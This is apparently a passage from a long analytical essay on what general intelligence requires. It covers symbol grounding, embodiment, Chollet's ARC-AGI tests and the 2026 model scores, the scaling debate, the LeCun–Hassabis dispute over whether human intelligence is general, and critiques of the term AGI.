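As Bakshi (2026) recounts in *What General Intelligence Requires*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad uses a Chinese–Chinese dictionary to illustrate what he calls the symbol grounding problem. The dictionary defines each symbol only with other symbols, so someone who knew no Chinese could look things up in it forever without learning what any word referred to. Harnad does not think that training a model on pictures solves the problem, because the pictures also reach the model as statistical patterns. But the brain also receives pictures as patterns of nerve impulses.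 The relevant difference would have to be that people can walk up to a thing and handle it, and a robot can do that as well.

### Linguistic form and meaning

The linguist Emily Bender has made the most influential argument of this type about language models. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller distinguished the form of language, such as marks or sounds, from its meaning, which they defined as the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to communicate. They argued that a system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn that relation.

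Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate desert islands who chat through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

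Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and its answers were useless. Current models give sensible advice about bears. They were trained on far more text than two islanders could ever write, including a good deal about bears, and many were also trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers. So the octopus was a poor guide to what such systems would be able to do. Whether they know what a bear is remains open, and better answers will not settle that question, because the argument is now the same as Searle's.

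Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite view. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review quotes him as saying in 2023 that a network learning to predict text is also "learning a world model". For example, to predict the name in the sentence of a detective story that reveals the murderer, it helps a great deal to have worked out who did it. Mitchell accepts that language, on the scale that developers use, captures an enormous amount about the physical and social worlds. But she thinks the models' strange and inconsistent errors show that whatever they have inside is not like our understanding. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) had likewise framed the dispute as one about "humanlike" understanding. Sutskever and Mitchell could therefore both be right, if the models have a world model that is unlike ours.

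Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, has since denied that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. If that is right, "artificial general intelligence" is unlikely to refer to one either.

### Whether thinking needs a body

The fourth fallacy Mitchell describes is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research suggesting that the brain's systems for thinking are extensively linked to those for sensing and moving, and that people build abstract ideas out of physical ones, as when we "grasp" a point. She sees human intelligence as a closely integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and says it is "not at all clear" that anyone could separate these.

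The evidence is about how people think, and a machine might reach similar results in another way. Language models have now proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, without ever having handled a physical object. A defender of embodiment can answer that the models learned from text written by people with bodies. This is true, but it makes the claim much weaker, because a later learner can get much of the knowledge by reading, even if someone needed a body to acquire it first.

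Dreyfus and Mitchell have a stronger case on physical skill. Dreyfus noted in 1972 that computers did best at the "higher" functions, such as logic, and worst at what we share with animals. The roboticist Hans Moravec later likewise observed that it is easier to give a computer an adult's score on an intelligence test than a one-year-old's perception and mobility, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. In a 2021 paper, Mitchell named self-driving cars and conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than people expected. ChatGPT appeared the following year and spread around the world. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but they still have the limits that LeCun pointed out to Musk.

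Dreyfus used table tennis as his example. A robot has to finish its calculations before the ball arrives, and he called the outlook "not very promising". Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, made fun of this in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He added that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong" and that Dreyfus classed "programs a beginner could write" as impossible. Papert has won the argument about table tennis. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 matches against human players, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players.

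Dreyfus thought a child acquires a skill by thrashing about until something works, and then following the single principle "Do that again." Engineers now train many robots by a version of this method, often in simulation, where a robot can make millions of attempts without breaking anything. The training runs on digital computers and doesn't require anyone to write down rules for the skill.

How much clumsiness counts against AGI depends on the definition. If AGI means human-level cognitive ability, a machine could have it without being able to make a bed, as some people with severe paralysis do. Clumsiness matters more under Gubrud's original definition, which includes industrial and military work.

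### Twenty-three proposed requirements

In July 2026, Subhomoy Bakshi, of a law firm in New Delhi, gathered many of these objections in *What General Intelligence Requires*. The paper lists 23 "structural constraints", by which Bakshi means properties any general intelligence would need. They include symbol grounding, embodiment, causal reasoning, curiosity, emotion, a continuous identity, cultural transmission and the ability to work within institutions. Bakshi draws them from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one does not carry over to the others. If so, neither larger models nor any single breakthrough would produce AGI.

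Bakshi takes general intelligence to be the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. A property stays on the list only if a system without it could not meet that standard across some significant class of domains. This is a sensible test. Bakshi says the list needs it because human beings are the only available example of general intelligence, which makes it easy to mistake a human peculiarity for a requirement. But Bakshi gives only six of the 23 properties the full analysis and describes the other seventeen as candidates.

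Several of these constraints would probably fail the test. One is continuity of identity, which contrasts a persistent being with a system that people can copy and reset. But if someone made a perfect copy of a surgeon, both surgeons could operate. Another constraint contrasts natural selection with design, which concerns where an ability came from. A designed system with the same abilities as an evolved one would pass any test of acquiring skills.

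Symbol grounding is one of the six, and even there the argument mixes different kinds of requirement. Bakshi argues from law that a system whose symbols do not refer to the shared world could not be a witness or a party to a contract. That may be true, but ten-year-olds generally cannot sign a binding contract either, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The developmental evidence shows that children form concepts by handling things, but it does not rule out other systems forming them in another way.

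The claim that progress cannot carry over from one constraint to another rests on Jerry Fodor's account of the sciences. Fodor pointed out that money can be coins, notes or ledger entries, so it cannot be defined in terms of physics. Bakshi infers that an advance at one level, such as computation, is not by itself an advance at another, such as social life. But printing banknotes gives a country more money, whether or not physics can define money. GPT-4 had no separate module for social understanding, yet in one study that Bakshi cites it matched or beat people on most tests of working out what others think and feel. The ability was fragile, since another study found that models did much worse when such questions were reworded, but it came from the same general training as GPT-4's other abilities.

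Fodor's point is also awkward to use against AI, because if the same kind of thing can exist in very different materials, as money can, a machine might have emotions, purposes or common sense in a form quite unlike ours. Bakshi does attach five predictions to the theory, each with a family of benchmarks and a result that would refute it. These predictions are useful, as Dreyfus's forecasts were, because they can be proved wrong.

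## Chollet's ARC tests and whether present methods are enough

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that AI systems lacked the ability to learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings, and published a test of that ability. He thought people might well build human-like intelligence, but not by feeding a system ever more examples of the tasks it would be judged on. For five years the results fitted this view. Between December 2024 and the autumn of 2026, AI systems beat three versions of the test in turn.

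### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For a single task, the formula is roughly

intelligence ∝ (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the new situations differ from those the system has already met. Priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is how much practice it needed. Chollet averages the result over a range of tasks. Suppose two systems start with almost no knowledge and reach the same standard at an equally unfamiliar game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20,000. They are equally skilled at the game, but by this measure the first is about a thousand times as intelligent at it.

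On this definition, high scores on familiar tasks prove little about a program's intelligence, because developers can achieve them by writing in the solution or supplying unlimited practice. If they write in the solution, the intelligence is the engineer's. To illustrate the effect of practice, Chollet imagines a program that stores a vast number of game situations, each with a good move, and always copies the move from the most similar one. Given enough data, it could master any video game but would learn nothing useful for the next. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

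Maudlin's look-up table also does badly on this definition, because its priors are larger than the universe. Chollet turned that kind of objection into something researchers could measure. The definition matters less to someone who wants a machine for one known job. A program that reads scans well is equally useful to a hospital whether it learned from a thousand scans or ten million. The definition matters a great deal for work that keeps changing, or where few examples exist.

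### A puzzle to solve

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a small invented puzzle of the same kind, with R for red, B for blue and W for a grey wall.

```
Example 1
R . . .        . . . .
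. . B .   ->   . . . .
. . . .        R . B .
W W W W        W W W W

Example 2
. . . W        . . . W
R . . W   ->   . . R W
. . . W        . . . W
B . . W        . . B W

Your turn
W W W W
. . . .        ?
. R . .
B . . R
```

The coloured squares slide until they reach the wall, so in the answer the row just under the wall is "B R . R" and the two rows below it are empty. The second example shows that the squares don't simply fall downwards, as someone who saw only the first might think.

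Real puzzles use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. They typically give two to six examples, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). A rule might be to complete a pattern or delete everything except the largest shape. Solving them requires no words or schooling, only basic ideas such as what an object is. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to others should not help.

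### Progress on the first two tests

Two people who attempted the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best entry in a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-coded operations. Among language models, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although OpenAI had greatly increased the computing power it used for training over those four years.

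In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. o3 was a reasoning model, a type that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers train these models by rewarding chains that end in correct answers. o3 cost about $4,500 a puzzle because it made so many attempts in parallel. A year later GPT-5.2 reached a similar score for about $12 a puzzle, largely because it made fewer attempts.

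Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop had by then set up the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the breakthrough to reasoning at the time of answering. Models trained only to predict text, without this step, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This is the best evidence in the series for Chollet's original view, because it separates the effect of scale from that of a new method.

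ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and promoted it with the slogan "Scale is not enough." It kept the earlier test's format, but people needed about five minutes for a typical puzzle instead of 30 seconds. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at $0.20 a puzzle. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 95%, and in December the winning competition entry scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

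The foundation suspects that models gained some of this skill by training on ARC puzzles or similar ones. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, though nobody had told it the code or the name of the test. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the reasoning that led to correct ones. Few of the test's puzzles would then be truly new to the model.

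Cognizant trained a small network only on ARC puzzles, and after about four hours on one processor it solved 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The network has 75 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading language model. It is as narrow as a chess program, so a good score does not prove generality, even on a test designed to detect it.

### Games without instructions

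ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, the controls or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practising on the public games would help less.

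Scores depend on how many moves a player needs. For each completed level, the score is

(h ÷ a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the AI made, with a cap slightly above the human level. If people need 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. Later levels count for more. The testers stop an AI that uses more than five times the human number of moves.

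At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The harsh scoring formula only partly explains this, since a model that completed every level as slowly as permitted would still have earned 4%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts by two later models that also scored below 1%. One recurring error was mistaking an unfamiliar game for a familiar one, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

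The claim that people can solve 100% of the games refers to people as a group. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished it. A typical person would not finish every game.

Scores then rose quickly. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with those in Faisal's report and ARC Prize's account of Astra.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between requests |
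|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

A model can do well on the puzzles but poorly at the games. In October 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but only 5.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

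### What Astra did, and why the set-up matters

The standard set-up discards a model's hidden reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model wrote down. The other set-up keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses it when it gets too long.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that memory made more difference to Astra's score than extra thinking. At its highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, for about $26,000. When it kept its reasoning, its best score was 99.9%, for about $19,000. Even with the effort setting at "none", it scored 96.7% when it could keep its earlier work.

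OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* says that keeping the reasoning and condensing it tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3% and compares it with Opus 5's 30.2%. But the 38.3% seems to come from the public games, which are easier than the private games Opus 5 was scored on.

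In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet sensibly ruled out software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. The foundation had good reason to exclude such software, because a program that Duke University researchers had built around Opus 4.6 raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

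Astra's 99.9% counts under Chollet's rule. It is also the better figure for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard set-up is better for comparing different companies' models, since every model gets the same interface. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, though it still expects a future AGI to manage without the extra help.

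With its reasoning kept and its effort set to the maximum, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only players who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from machines, and it acknowledged that this was no longer the case.

The comparison favoured Astra in two ways. Only moves in the game count, so Astra could reason for any length of time before each one, while people had about 20 minutes a game. The testers also paid people a $5 bonus for each game they solved, but nothing extra for solving it in few moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with roughly $13 for a human attempt before bonuses. These points qualify the claim that Astra learns more efficiently than people, but they do not fully account for its nearly perfect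 score on games nobody had explained to it.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said in advance that beating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove a system had this ability, and said so again after Astra beat it. The test's games are small, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. Much human work has none of these features. A manager learning to run a failing school, for example, has to decide what would count as success.

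Newer models may also have practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 was the first leading model developed after the test's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 score with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved on its predecessor by much less. Opus 5 quickly recognised common rules in Witness, but it did worse than the older model when one game combined rules in a less familiar way. Practice on this type of game would produce these results, but they do not show that Anthropic trained on the test itself.

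The result still matters. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that, when the foundation launched the games, Chollet said a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. Scores rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six months. Chollet and the foundation should be held to that statement, and so far they have kept to it, with ARC Prize calling Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization".

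### The case against scaling and the case for it

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks generalise well to cases that resemble their training data but badly to other cases. In one of his early demonstrations, a network learned to repeat binary numbers from examples that were all even and therefore ended in 0. Given an odd number such as 1111, it produced 1110. It had learned that the last digit is always 0, whereas a person would see that the task was to copy the number.

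Marcus expects this weakness to show less often in larger networks but to remain, because more training data leave fewer cases unfamiliar. He also expects such systems to be unreliable, since users cannot tell when a question falls outside what the system has learned. He therefore wants developers to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. Others add that the supply of training text is running out. Sutskever, whose own work had done much to establish scaling, told a conference in December 2024 that "we have but one internet".

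The case for scaling rests partly on a 2020 finding by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the computing power C used to train it grows, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05). Ten times as much computing reduces the error by about 11%, and a million times as much halves it. Small improvements in prediction nevertheless came with the wider range of abilities seen in GPT-3 and its successors. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a historical case in 2019, arguing that general methods that exploit more computing power had repeatedly beaten systems into which researchers had built their own knowledge.

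Kaplan's curve describes error on text like the training text, so it does not address Marcus's complaint, which is about how models handle material unlike that text. ARC-AGI-1 tested that complaint directly, and Marcus and Chollet were right about models that only predicted text. Astra's results are harder to reconcile with Marcus's view, because the private games were designed to differ from the public ones, and a system that could only repeat what it had seen should not have mastered nearly all of them.

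### How "present methods" changed

In 2020, the case for scaling was about larger networks and more text. By 2026, the leading systems also learned from rewards for correct reasoning, kept a working memory and ran their own programs. Someone who says that "present methods" have succeeded may mean all of these methods together, while someone who says that scaling failed may mean only larger networks and more text. A 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI is ambiguous in the same way.

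Supporters of scaling can point out that the core of Astra is still a language model and that developers use more computing power for the new training too. Marcus can answer that the systems improved when they started to use symbols, as he had recommended. In 2025 he said o3's use of computer code had accidentally vindicated him.

The games provide evidence for both claims. Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record positions, rules and plans, almost as a programmer would. In a separate trial that let it write code, it built a maze-solving program for one game, then added others to handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. Earlier, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and plan with it. The models scored 99% on the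 public games with no change to their networks.

The opposite experiment, using symbols without a neural network, had more modest results. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes such a program, which scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, the two together scored 31.5%, better than either alone.

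Marcus was right that symbols help, and the supporters of scaling were right that engineers did not have to build the symbolic part by hand, since Astra learned to write its own during training. The argument would be more useful if both sides said in advance which changes would count as a new method. Otherwise, supporters can credit any success to scaling, and critics can cite any change in technique as proof that scaling failed.

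### What the tests leave open

The ARC tests have settled two narrower questions. They showed that making text-predicting networks larger was not enough, on its own, to solve puzzles that most people find easy. They also showed that systems built around such networks can now work out the rules of small unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people who succeed at them. Critics can therefore no longer claim, without qualification, that AI never improves at learning in unfamiliar settings.

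Continual learning is a better candidate, and Hassabis named it among the gaps in January 2026. It means gaining and keeping new knowledge and skills after training, as people do throughout their lives. The adjustable numbers in a language model normally stay fixed while people use it. Astra learned each game's rules as it played, but playing did not change the network, so after 55 games it was no better prepared for a 56th. The human testers, who tried about nine games in a session, could use what they learned in one game in the next.

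ARC-AGI-3 barely tests this, because no game requires the player to remember an earlier one. But its results show how much a model's score depends on memory that other software supplies. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra still lost about 30 points when it had to rely on its notes alone.

Researchers disagree about whether a good enough record could replace continual learning. The winners of ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code. This may be enough for many office jobs. But the record of a ten-year career would be enormous, condensing it would lose details, and some skills are hard to write down. A fair test would give a system a hundred related tasks over several months, then check whether it had become faster and could still do the first task.

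In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes another weakness. He writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user meant, and that user feedback was mostly negative. These are impressions, not measurements, but they concern the kind of loosely defined task that the games leave out.

ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due early in 2027 and is meant to measure invention, which means creating new ideas rather than using known ones. This is a different standard from the one Chollet gave in 2024, when he said that AGI would have arrived when nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Few people ever have an important new idea, so if ARC-AGI-4 requires one, a machine could fail it and still be as intelligent as most people.

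## LeCun, Hassabis and whether human intelligence is general

ARC Prize, like most organisations that define AGI, treats people as the model of general intelligence. LeCun thinks this is a mistake, arguing that human intelligence is specialised. He made the case on 15 December 2025 in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said there was "no such thing as general intelligence" and that our generality was "simply an illusion". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well at every computable task. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

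### LeCun's case that people are specialists

LeCun's example on the podcast was chess. A good player has to search a branching tree of moves and replies, and people cannot hold enough of it in memory. "We suck at it," he said. Programs beat even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest human player, yet no robot can match the physical skills of a cat. LeCun thinks human intelligence seems general to us only because we don't notice the tasks we cannot do.

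He had made the argument more precisely in an earlier interview with Lex Fridman, the AI Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. He imagined cutting a baby's optic nerve, which carries about a million fibres from the eye to the brain, and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. The same information would still reach the brain, but he was sure the child would never learn to see as well as other children. Neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, and the scrambled nerve would send neighbouring points of a scene to distant parts of the cortex. LeCun offered no experimental evidence, but the prediction is plausible.

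LeCun also compared the patterns a brain could recognise with all possible patterns. If each fibre is either on or off, a rule for recognising a pattern assigns yes or no to every combination of inputs. Three inputs have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and since each can be assigned either yes or no, there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. For n inputs, there are 2^(2^n) possible rules.

| Inputs | Combinations | Possible rules |
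|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1.8 × 10^308 |

For a million fibres, the number of combinations has 301,030 digits, and the number of rules is 2 raised to the number of combinations. LeCun concluded that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules.

He is certainly right about that. Turing's highest estimate of the brain's storage was 10^15 binary digits. A device with that much memory has at most 2^(10^15) possible states, so it can represent at most that many rules, and there are more possible rules than that for just 50 inputs. But the same limit applies to any computer with that much memory, and a larger memory raises it by only a few inputs. If "general" means able to represent every rule, nothing anyone could build would be general.

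Almost all of these rules are also useless. A rule with 20 inputs consists of about a million yes-or-no answers, and almost none of these rules can be described much more briefly than by listing every answer. Being unable to learn such a list is hardly a gap in anyone's intelligence.

LeCun's best answer is that there may be useful patterns we cannot perceive. We describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, and treat the movements of its molecules as heat. Those movements might have a strong structure that our brains are not wired to notice. This is possible, but people have used instruments and mathematics to discover many things they cannot perceive, including radio waves.

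### Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines

Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from, but said a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called both the brain and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as language models) "approximate Turing Machines". He also said it was amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

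The point about invention is the stronger of the two. People can design airliners, a skill that natural selection never favoured, so human learning extends far beyond the tasks that shaped it. Invention also helps with the scrambled optic nerve. A scientist with recordings from the fibres could use a computer to find which ones usually fire together, infer that they come from neighbouring points, and reconstruct the picture. Even if the visual cortex is highly specialised, people who can reason and use tools are much less so.

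The appeal to Turing machines doesn't show that human intelligence is general. A home computer from the 1980s would also be an approximate Turing machine if it had enough extra memory. It could run any program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent, because somebody has to supply the program.

Learning is harder than running a program, and no single program can learn everything computable. Suppose a program predicts the next digit in any sequence of zeros and ones. A second program can run the first and always output the opposite of its prediction. This sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong. A learner with more time and memory could learn that sequence, but the same method would produce another sequence that the new learner could not predict. Hassabis's claim therefore holds only if time and memory can grow to suit each problem.

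LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that the brain is even approximately able to run every algorithm. Even if it is, they say, its limited memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but Hassabis had already conceded that practical systems have to specialise.

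### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides accept the no-free-lunch theorem. Its best-known form, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, is about methods of searching for the best solution to a problem. *The Relativity of AGI* uses a version about learning, which says that all learning methods have the same expected error if every possible problem counts equally.

The rules with three inputs show why. Suppose three judges each vote yes or no on a contestant, and a learner has to work out which votes let a contestant through. It has seen the results for seven of the eight combinations, all except three yes votes, and they all fit majority rule. Only two of the 256 possible rules fit these results. One is majority rule, and the other differs only in rejecting a contestant with three yes votes. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally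 likely, so predicting that a contestant with three yes votes gets through is no better than predicting the opposite.

In a real contest, the second rule would be absurd. If majority rule is 99 times as likely, a learner that expects it will be right 99% of the time. The theorem is still true, but it averages over all rules, counting absurd ones as much as sensible ones. Real-world problems have a lot of structure, and a learner whose inductive bias suits this structure does better on them and worse mainly on problems that never arise.

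The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is better than others across all possible problems, but not one that is good at everything people do. *The Relativity of AGI* proves that if a critic can choose any mix from a fixed list of tasks, a system's average can fall as low as its score on its worst task. Someone who was excellent at 99 tasks and hopeless at echolocation would then count as hopeless, because the critic could choose a mix that was all echolocation. This is a good reason to say which tasks matter, but the person's ability at the other 99 is still real.

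### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace AGI as their goal. They say a useful goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that each existing definition fails at least one of these tests. Universal intelligence is not feasible with finite resources. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent, because they call human intelligence general when it is not. Definitions that require a machine to perform a wide range of tasks are hard to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

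They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which can learn to outperform people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but they object to calling such a system general and to using human intelligence as the benchmark.

Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation starts from limited resources. A system that divided a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. In biology, an organism suited to many environments never has the ideal combination of traits for any one of them. In machine learning, training a network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same adjustable numbers. They cite AlphaFold as a success for focusing on one problem,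 and doubt that an AI that also folded laundry would be as good at predicting how proteins fold.

The argument about energy rules out a system that learns infinitely many tasks, but not one that learns ten thousand. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, as it does for language models. A specialist may still do better at any one task, but AGI only has to match people, who also divide their time among many tasks.

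Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system could match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different questions to different parts of its network. Successful broad systems may well work this way. But if every successful generalist counts as a collection of specialists, it is hard to see what evidence could contradict the claim that specialised systems outperform general ones.

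They also object to the field's reliance on language models, partly because of an argument LeCun has made about errors. If each word of an answer has an independent probability e of being wrong, the probability that all n words are right is (1 − e)^n. With a 1% chance of error per word, a 100-word answer would be right 37% of the time and a 1,000-word answer only 0.004% of the time. The formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake, but reasoning models can correct some of their errors and often reach the right answer after thousands of words of working.

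If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, human-level AI is not a natural stage of development. Machines would pass people at different tasks at different times, as they already have at chess, and nothing special would happen when they passed us at the last one. This fits the view of Genewein and colleagues that the human level is not a special point on the scale of intelligence.

But SAI is a more ambitious goal than AGI. A machine that had learned to outperform people at every human task would be at least an AGI and probably close to a superintelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that no single copy would need all those skills at once, since one copy could specialise in proteins and another in laundry. Similarly, a child might become a surgeon or a concert pianist but rarely both. SAI therefore keeps the sort of generality that people have and only renames it.

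It also has a measurement problem, because Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. A system that learned ten board games overnight but took a year to learn plumbing could count as a fast learner or a slow one, depending on how the tasks are weighted.

### A general factor in models' scores

Psychologists use "general intelligence" differently, to mean the g factor that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Statisticians look for such a factor by finding the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between people. In human tests, it typically accounts for 40–60% of that variation.

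Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated AI models as test-takers. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but 58% of the scores were missing. The main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all five core benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

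A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed this trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found about 66%.

The factor also seemed to weaken. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes this to developers first all using larger networks and more data, then starting to specialise in areas such as reasoning and code. That would support LeCun's view that specialisation wins, but seven models per period is a very small sample, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks, their scores differ less and chance accounts for more of the difference, which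 could have weakened the factor even if developers had not specialised.

Krakauer also reports trade-offs between skills, but the average correlation is roughly what the method would produce anyway. After removing the general factor, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations, with an average of −0.24. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own general level on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The evidence that some skills go together is more interesting. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

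The strength of the factor cannot establish whether a model is an AGI, because the factor describes differences between models. If three models scored 10%, 20% and 30% on every test, one factor would account for all the variation, even though none of the models did well on any test.

### Whether "AGI" names anything

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender make the more radical objection that AGI has no precise meaning and "does not refer to any particular imminent technology". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement with Microsoft defined it by the ability to generate $100 billion in profit.

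Hanna and Bender think companies choose definitions of AGI that suit their business interests and use the term to inspire awe, as they once used "AI". They also worry about the term's political effects. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has argued that we need not worry about emissions from AI because AGI will solve climate change. That prediction is a poor reason to delay cutting emissions if nobody can say what AGI is.

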